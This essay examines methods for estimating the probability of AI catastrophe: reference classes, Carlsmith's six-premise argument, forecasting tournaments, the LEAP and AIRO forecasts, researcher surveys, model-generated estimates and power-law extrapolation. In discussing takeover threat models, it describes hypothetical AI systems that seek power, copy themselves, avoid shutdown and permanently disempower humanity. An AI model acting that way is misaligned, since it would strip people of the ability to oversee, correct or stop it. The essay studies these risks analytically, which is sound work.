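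Thomas's argument about Supervolcano shows why this does not follow. Survival is evidence, and it has to be counted along with the failures. Suppose people have made 50 independent prophecies of extinction, each with the same chance of being right. If that chance were 10 percent, humanity would have had only a 0.5 percent chance of surviving all 50. If it were 1 percent, the chance of surviving would have been 61 percent. Our survival is therefore more than 100 times as likely under the lower figure. The same reasoning answers Freitas-Groff's worry that observers will tend to find natural risks low because they could not have existed otherwise, provided that we again treat our own survival as evidence.

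Ordinary selection effects distort the record of past warnings more. People remember a wrong warning as a failed prophecy, but they remember a correct warning about a war or an epidemic as part of the history of that event. Some warnings also turn out false because people act on them. Carlsmith says that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread much further than they had by 2021, and fear of that spread may have helped limit it. Such a warning looks false in a list of predictions even though it was useful.

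The prophecies are not independent either. A hundred dates derived from the same scripture are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Under Jeffreys's prior, the chance that the next prophecy is right is about 1 percent after 50 independent failures and 8 percent after five. A better test would use predictions of disasters that leave survivors, such as famines and financial crashes, because survivors could count the correct predictions as well as the failed ones. A fair sample would have to include every serious warning made at the time, whatever happened afterwards.

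### Whether any number can justify policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these comparisons can support a probability estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but that all three fail for AI.

They accept that no reference class is perfectly correct, so the problem is one of degree. Two reasonable choices of past drivers might change an estimate of someone's car accident risk by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. Animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents resemble AI much less than past drivers resemble the person being insured. In their view, none of these classes provides any information about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

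A good theory can make up for missing cases by connecting them to cases people have seen. For example, astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, while data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. No comparable theory connects today's AI to the loss of control over a future system, because whether that happens depends on technical progress and on what governments do.

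That leaves personal judgement as the basis for an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a forecasting tournament in which the more worried AI experts and the less worried superforecasters gave estimates at least 100 times apart. They show that comparing forecasters' track records cannot realistically settle such a disagreement when the events are very rare. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports anything below 1 percent as 1 percent, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing with confidence that she is the worse forecaster would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

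This is a strong argument against deferring to anyone's track record on extinction, but it does not show that the high estimates are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why forecasters might overstate the risk, such as that worried people tend to enter the field, and deliberately leave aside reasons they might understate it. They justify this by arguing that the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom. In a liberal democracy, they say, a government should not base heavy restrictions on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

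A reader commented on the essay, asking why policies should not have to work well if the risk is high as well as if it is low, given the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor had also written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk.

Refusing to give a number also does not remove the need to choose. Carlsmith makes this point when he writes that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even without explicit forecasts. Suppose a precaution would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage. It pays for itself if the probability of the disaster is above

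10 billion / (0.1 × 100 trillion) = 0.1 percent.

A government that rejects the precaution because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 1,000, whether or not any official believes that. The calculation lets officials ask whether the risk is above or below a threshold, which is easier than estimating its exact probability. It does not estimate the risk itself, and the effect of the precaution may be as uncertain as the risk.

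Weak reference classes can sometimes be useful. Freitas-Groff expected the objection that people would just play "reference-class tennis", each choosing the class that suits them. He replied that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a given number. Only one of his classes, the effect of humans on megafauna, gives a probability of extinction well above 50 percent. Someone who thinks AI has a 90 percent chance of causing extinction therefore has to explain why people are in a worse position than megafauna were. The classes are less useful for setting a lower limit, since several include figures at or near zero. They also limit only a reasonable starting estimate, because AI could differ from every class in the same direction.

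Narayanan and Kapoor's position has developed since 2024. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026 with Rishi Bommasani, they call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and want to measure progress towards it for early warning. But they expect that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They give no probability of catastrophe.

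Their policy advice still follows their 2024 principle. They favour a wide range of defences, above all making society more resilient, which would be useful across many levels of risk, and they criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI down. This preference is easier to defend without a probability estimate than a ban would be, but it still depends on a judgement that institutions will have time to adapt, which they might not if AI research automated itself quickly enough.

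### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith tried to estimate the risk without a reference class for the whole event. He broke one route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

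| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an acceptable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
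| This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5 percent and called it highly unstable. In May 2022, about a year after releasing the report, he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent without publishing new figures for the premises. He must have become more worried about at least one of the last four premises, because their original figures multiply to only 9.9 percent even if the first two, which concern whether people will build such systems, are certain.

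The chain makes disagreement easier to locate. Two people who both say 5 percent may find that one doubts that AI will seek power and the other doubts that it could succeed. But the chain covers only one kind of danger, so the final probability excludes others, such as a government using obedient AI to commit genocide.

Multiplying many steps can also make an outcome look too unlikely. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who gets through the early stages has shown strengths that will probably help in the later ones, and Silver took too little account of this when he gave even odds at every stage. Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so it should include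 such effects, but people can easily fail to raise the later numbers enough.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a related complaint. Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong, so every premise is another chance for things to turn out well. One could instead list what has to go right for people to be permanently safe. If there were five such requirements, each with a 90 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be 59 percent and the risk 41 percent. Both lists are valid in principle, and a perfectly consistent person would get the same answer from either.

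Carlsmith acknowledged the problem in the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in both directions. He also pointed out that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things have to be true at once.

### The spread behind the product

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates objected that a single number for each premise hides how uncertain people are. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each premise in a version of Carlsmith's chain, assuming that someone builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7 percent chance of catastrophe.

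Bates then simulated 5,000 worlds. For each one, he picked a respondent at random for each question and multiplied their answers together. The risk was below 3 percent in about half of these worlds and at least 50 percent in about 5 percent of them. The geometric mean was 1.6 percent, which Bates presented as his best estimate.

The results lean towards low risk because high probabilities at some steps cannot make up for a low one at another. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth step that is certain doesn't raise the product. Bates took the method from a paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on why astronomers see no aliens. An average of 5 billion alien civilisations might reflect equal chances of 10 billion and none, in which case seeing none would not be surprising.

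But the chance of an AI catastrophe is already a probability, unlike a number of civilisations. If half of all possible worlds have a risk of 0.1 percent and the other half 30 percent, the geometric mean is 1.7 percent, but someone who does not know which world they live in faces a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Because Bates drew the answers independently, the arithmetic mean across his worlds should be close to the 18.7 percent he started with. His method therefore shows the spread of opinion without reducing the overall risk. He accepts that people could argue about which average gives fair betting odds.

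The spread is useful to know because, if AI is either quite safe or very dangerous, research that could tell these possibilities apart is much more valuable than if everyone faced the same middling risk. Bates found that the question of whether people could contain a misbehaving AI was especially informative. At that step, his self-described experts put the chance of the AI overpowering humanity at 76 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for all respondents.

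It is less clear that Bates's worlds are possible. They mix different people's opinions, and some combine one person's optimism with another's pessimism in ways that nobody believes. Bates warned that the method fails if the answers are correlated. They may well be, since a person who thinks AI is hard to align may also think it is hard to contain. When he asked respondents for the overall risk directly, the average was 23.2 percent, somewhat above the product. The model also assumes that people build only one AGI, so containing the first would end the danger. Freitas-Groff's own figures rose by a factor of 10 to 100 when he treated every new system as a separate risk.

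### Base rates inside the chain

An estimate that breaks the event into steps still needs past cases. When Carlsmith considers whether people would correct a dangerous AI in time, he mentions that accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that societies have avoided human cloning. These precedents support his view that disaster is far from inevitable even after AI starts to misbehave. But they are a small and favourable selection, and a list that included fossil fuels would look less encouraging.

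*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explicitly reintroduces reference classes. It starts from the risk estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers, which had a median of 9.15 percent. A distribution fitted to their answers puts about one expert in ten above 17 percent and one in twenty above 27 percent. Users can then add estimates based on broader comparisons, such as the arrival of a second intelligent species, and choose how much weight to give them.

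The table uses a simple weighted average to combine the reviewers' median with Freitas-Groff's two overall means, although his figures cover only extinction and the reviewers' also cover a permanent loss of power.

| Weight on the chain and on the reference classes | With the arithmetic mean, 4% | With the geometric mean, 0.03% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| 1 to 1 | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| 1 to 3 | 5.3% | 2.3% |

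All six results are between 2 and 8 percent, even though one set of inputs differs by a factor of more than 100. They are close mostly because they all use the reviewers' 9.15 percent. Someone who gave the chain no weight would get 4 percent or 0.03 percent, and replacing the reviewers with a more optimistic or pessimistic group would change all six results.

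## Forecasts of AI catastrophe by experts, superforecasters and AI models

Reference classes narrow down the risk from AI so little that most published estimates are judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people predict events, has been collecting such judgements since 2022. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which puts similar questions to four leading AI models and reports their median answer.

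Both projects forecast the risk of a global catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills about a tenth of the world's population or more. The figures below come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the panel's answers from May and June 2026, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduced AIRO.

| Median forecast of an AI-caused global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
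|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while under rapid progress it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because governments and the public have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

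AIRO's 6 percent figure for 2050 aggregates forecasts from four AI models, which ranged from 1.5 percent (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Only Opus 5's forecast was lower than the human experts'.

Spreading each forecast over the years it covers gives a hazard rate, or average probability per year. The experts' unconditional forecasts imply a nearly constant hazard of 0.06 to 0.09 percent a year for the rest of the century. AIRO's imply about 0.11 percent a year until 2030, 0.29 percent from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14 percent after that. These rates are rough because medians for different dates can come from different respondents. A constant hazard is more plausible for asteroid impacts than for a fast-changing technology, and the experts' nearly constant rate may partly reflect people picking a round number for each date.

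LEAP's experts gave a 4.2 percent probability of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050, and AIRO's figure was 8.5 percent. Nearly all of this gap comes from AI, since subtracting the AI figures leaves 2.2 and 2.5 percent. However, AI risk is hard to separate from other risks. Panelists who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe. For example, a pandemic engineered with an AI's help could be counted under AI or under other causes.

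### The dispute over p(doom)

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports his claim that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of 2030. The post had over 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and the alarm grew when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade.

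AI researchers call the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe p(doom). Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use the term to mean human extinction, and others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. The highest figure he collected was 99.99 percent, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave 10 to 20 percent, but added that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

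The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the probability of extinction at 10 percent or more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Some warnings give no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon, which could mean 1 percent or 50 percent.

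| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction | None given | At least 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | About 2029 | 70% |
| LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2050 | 2% |
| AIRO | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2050 | 6% |

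Few of these forecasts can be compared directly, but Hubinger's can be roughly compared with those from LEAP and AIRO. At the hazard rates above, the LEAP experts' forecasts imply about a 0.8 percent chance of a global catastrophe in the decade to 2036, and AIRO's about 2 percent. Hubinger's figure is at least 12 times the experts' and five times AIRO's. The true gap is wider because Hubinger's figure is for extinction, which is less likely than the broader catastrophe that the LEAP and AIRO forecasts cover.

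LEAP's catastrophe question would not count a loss of control in which an AI system took power permanently but killed less than a tenth of humanity. AIRO has a separate forecast for disempowerment. Someone could therefore give LEAP 2 percent and a journalist 20 percent without contradiction. Even careful sources blur the difference between extinction and other catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute describes an estimate of 25 percent by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a chance of extinction, while Scribner describes Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome".

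### The 2022 tournament

Disagreement this large predates the current generation of AI. From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports the median forecasts for 2100 from all causes combined. The experts gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while the superforecasters gave 9 percent and 1 percent. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

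People who gave a high probability of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high probabilities for pandemics and nuclear war. These dangers share some causes, such as weak international cooperation, but the pattern suggests that people's answers depend on their general outlook as well as their knowledge of each subject.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' answers. The participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk from every source, but that skill does not establish that their risk estimates were more accurate.

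Hardly any participants changed their minds, despite the financial incentives. In the online discussion of the results, several blamed the format. They had argued in written comments with mostly anonymous teammates, and one said he had waited more than a week for replies and by then had forgotten his own reasoning.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

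The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 percent at the start to 20 percent at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their disagreement.

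Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant kinds of thinking, and the worried group gave 88 percent. They disagreed about what happens next:

- how long it would take to get from there to AI far beyond humans in every way that matters
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
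- whether killing every living person would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The groups differed especially widely on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They nearly agreed about the next thousand years. The sceptics put a 30 percent chance on AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. If the sceptics had spread their 30 percent evenly, more than 2 percent would fall before 2100, nearly 20 times their figure for an existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore have expected most of the harm to come later or to be less severe.

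The two groups also began from different reference classes. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought a poor guide to the future. A reader of the study defended the worried group, saying that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another reader replied that this does not make long arguments more reliable.

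Raising a sceptic's probability of an AI catastrophe from 0.12 to 20 percent would take evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might provide some of this evidence. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI can do dangerous things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

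The institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so the lack of movement is weaker evidence than it seems about whether argument changes minds in general. A random group of experts might have included more who were open to persuasion.

### How the first predictions turned out

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the predictions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

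| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the probability of all four occurring would be 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 based on the experts'. But fast progress in language models would raise all four scores together, so each group's errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

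The experts did worse on other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal.

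Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risk by 2100, for any risk the institute examined. The early results therefore did not show whose long-term estimates to trust, as the institute had hoped they would.

Part of the reason may be that the test did not distinguish well between better and worse forecasters. Many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, so nearly everyone scored well, and scores that close together make any correlation hard to detect. A deeper problem is that benchmark scores have little to do with what the two sides dispute. The sceptics in the 2023 project expected powerful AI as confidently as their opponents did, so a sceptic who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics could still be right that people will keep control. One reader noted that some forecasters with unusually strong records,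 such as the group Samotsvety, give higher AI risks than the average superforecaster, but admitted that this sample was tiny and hand-picked.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a median forecast of a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of these problems that year, and that AI did solve one before the year ended.

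If forecasters underestimate how fast AI capabilities will advance, their catastrophe figures are probably too low as well, but LEAP's scenarios suggest that the error is limited. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in 2025 gave the rapid scenario only a 23 percent chance and the slow one 28 percent, although a reader objected that the institute had misreported the answers to that question. If rapid progress were certain, the median expert's figures would be 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100, about twice the unconditional ones, and the figure for the decade to 2036 would be around 2 percent. Underestimating the speed of AI progress therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the panel's estimates and Hubinger's.

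### Who gets asked, and how

Forecasters are also a biased sample. About 42 percent of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that pays close attention to extinction risks, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. In 2026, LEAP's more mixed panel of experts gave a 10 percent chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 from any cause, half the figure given by the tournament's experts and close to the superforecasters' 9 percent. Because AI had advanced enormously since the tournament, the difference between the panels probably explains the lower figure better than a decline in experts' concern does.

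People who work at AI companies are self-selected. Someone who thinks AI will never be very important has little reason to join, and someone who expects it to cause a disaster may refuse to join or, like Coxon, leave. Safety teams attract people who already think the danger is serious. The views of Hubinger's colleagues are therefore evidence of what people close to the technology fear, but they do not represent the views of computer scientists in general.

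In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

A mean that far above the median comes from a minority with very high estimates, and it is sensitive to who replies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 50 percent and the other 900 put it at 1 percent. The true mean is 5.9 percent. If half the worried researchers answer the survey but only a tenth of the others do, the mean of the responses is 18.5 percent, while the median is still 1 percent.

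A survey of an audience at Harvard University in March 2026 shows how much selection can affect estimates. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put nearly the same question to people who had come to hear Soares talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. The difference may be partly due to the rapid progress of AI since 2023 and to the wording of the Harvard question, which told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But 93 percent of this audience also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 poll.

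The mean estimate rose to 56.9 percent after the event. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Newcomers' estimates may depend heavily on which speaker they heard last.

The form of the question can affect a forecast even more than the choice of forecasters. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an experiment the institute ran on the public. When it asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed.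 That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 750.

Critics have also objected to the survey of AI researchers naming extinction in its question at all, for example in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A team at the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation instead asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and existential threats were not the main answer (*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54 percent of the same researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, while only 9 percent saw more risks than benefits. The UCL survey took place in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared. Its results do not contradict the 5 percent median, because a researcher can worry most about disinformation and still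 think there is a 1 in 20 chance of something far worse.

More recent studies report unease among AI researchers but give no probability of catastrophe. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided over whether AI will rapidly improve itself and how dangerous that would be. Its participants were chosen for the diversity of their views, so the study is better suited to showing the range of opinion than to measuring how common each opinion is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could reasonably favour this whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent, so their estimates of the risk can't be inferred from the survey result.

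### AI models as forecasters

AI models don't choose whether to take part in a survey, and they can answer any number of questions without tiring. In the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web every week, reads what it finds, and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The reason to take the results seriously is that in July 2026 an AI model matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting on questions whose answers later become known.

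That is strong evidence of skill on ordinary questions, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on human track records for very rare events, and the same objection applies to AI models.

Alexander doubts that forecasting skill carries over fully even to less extreme questions. He discussed this with researchers at the institute, which about a year earlier had found AI models significantly worse at conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of what will happen if something else does. The researchers thought the models had probably improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

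AIRO relies on conditional forecasts to link risk to capabilities. When each model assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than it expected (the 75th percentile of its own forecast), its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. The same increase would raise the overall figure from 0.47 to 0.67 percent. But even a perfect conditional forecast would not show that faster progress causes the extra risk. A race between companies, for example, might both speed up progress and lead them to neglect safety. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed, to study whether AI models can distinguish causation from correlation.

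A third weakness is that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, even with methods that work well in other fields. Alexander therefore calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". The best AI models have made this mistake along with the best human forecasters.

Harford's doubts are more basic. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work led to the idea of superforecasters, improved forecasting by making people define an event precisely, set a deadline, and wait. With extinction, as Harford points out, waiting is not a satisfactory way to check. He sees some value in AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses, which people can compare with events. (He gives its figure for an AI catastrophe by 2050 as under 5 percent, although it was 6 percent at the launch.)

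Harford also questions whether an accurate number would help. He retells the story of planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but never asked whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government can't tell from a p(doom) of 10 percent what to prevent. This criticism of a single number is fair, but it applies less to forecasts that compare scenarios or policies. AI models, however, have done worst at these conditional forecasts.

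AI models also may not add an independent opinion. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the extinction question from the 2023 researcher survey, using the same wording and no web access. The median answer was 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the middle 90 percent of researchers had answered between 0 and 70 percent. Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which narrows the spread a little but cannot explain such a large difference.

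Kauk thinks the models mostly repeat what people have written, including published polls, as modified by the companies' training. In 18 percent of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If he is right, 241 matching answers are closer to one opinion than to 241 independent ones, and they give the false impression that researchers agree.

Kauk also found that a typical model's estimate rose from 7 percent for the cheapest models to 13.2 percent for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Giving models more time to reason left their best estimate almost unchanged but raised the upper end of their range. More capable models might give higher estimates because they understand the danger better, or because they have absorbed more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests training models without published estimates to see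 whether their answers stay the same. AIRO's models can look up LEAP's figures before giving their own, so developers would also have to block such estimates from their web searches.

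## Inferring large AI disasters from small ones

The sizes of smaller AI failures might indicate how likely an AI catastrophe is, even though none has happened. Rougier and colleagues similarly used ordinary volcanic eruptions to help estimate the frequency of super-eruptions.

### Power laws

To extrapolate from small disasters to large ones, we need to know how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Researchers often use a power law, in which the probability that an event exceeds size x is

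P(size > x) ∝ x^(−α).

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. An event 100 times larger is 100 times rarer if α is 1, but only 10 times rarer if α is 0.5.

If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, about 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building (Clauset 2019, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*). When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so the average of the events recorded so far never settles down, because eventually an event occurs that is far larger than all the earlier ones.

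### Wars and epidemics

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed this pattern in wars in the mid-twentieth century. Clauset tested it on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with α of about 0.53. (He reports 1.53, the exponent for the probability of an exact size, which is always one higher.)

Those 51 wars in 181 years amount to 0.28 a year. The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, was about 2,360 times larger than the smallest of them. Under the fitted curve, the share of these wars at least that large should be 2,360^(−0.53), or 0.016. The probability of such a war starting is therefore about 0.28 × 0.016 = 0.0045 a year, or 36 percent over a century. Clauset's fuller calculation, which allows for uncertainty in the fitted curve, gives 43 percent.

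Both figures assume that the risk of war has not changed since 1823, which is disputed. Wars with more than about 26,600 battle deaths began every 6 years on average before 1940, but only every 13 years from 1940 to 2003. Clauset simulated histories with a constant risk, and 62 percent of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1940. He calculated that the peace would have to last about another century to be convincing evidence of a change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found changes around 1910 and 1950, while *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no decline in war sizes measured by raw battle deaths. There have been too few large wars for the data to rule out a moderate fall in the risk.

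Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 outbreaks since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They fitted the tail to the 25 or so outbreaks with more than 200,000 deaths and estimated α at about 0.62, although given their standard error it could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.7. A power law with α below 1 has an infinite average, but the true average must be finite because a disease cannot kill more people than are alive. They therefore used a curve that follows a power law at the sizes seen so far but falls off near the world's population.

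Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a lognormal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. A power law was adequate only for the 21 largest, and its exponent rose with the minimum death toll he used, starting from 0.34 at 33,000 deaths. Although the two distributions are similar within the record, they give different probabilities for larger epidemics. Of epidemics that kill more than 33,000 people, about 3 percent would kill at least a tenth of today's world population under Corral's power law, compared with about 0.5 percent under his lognormal.

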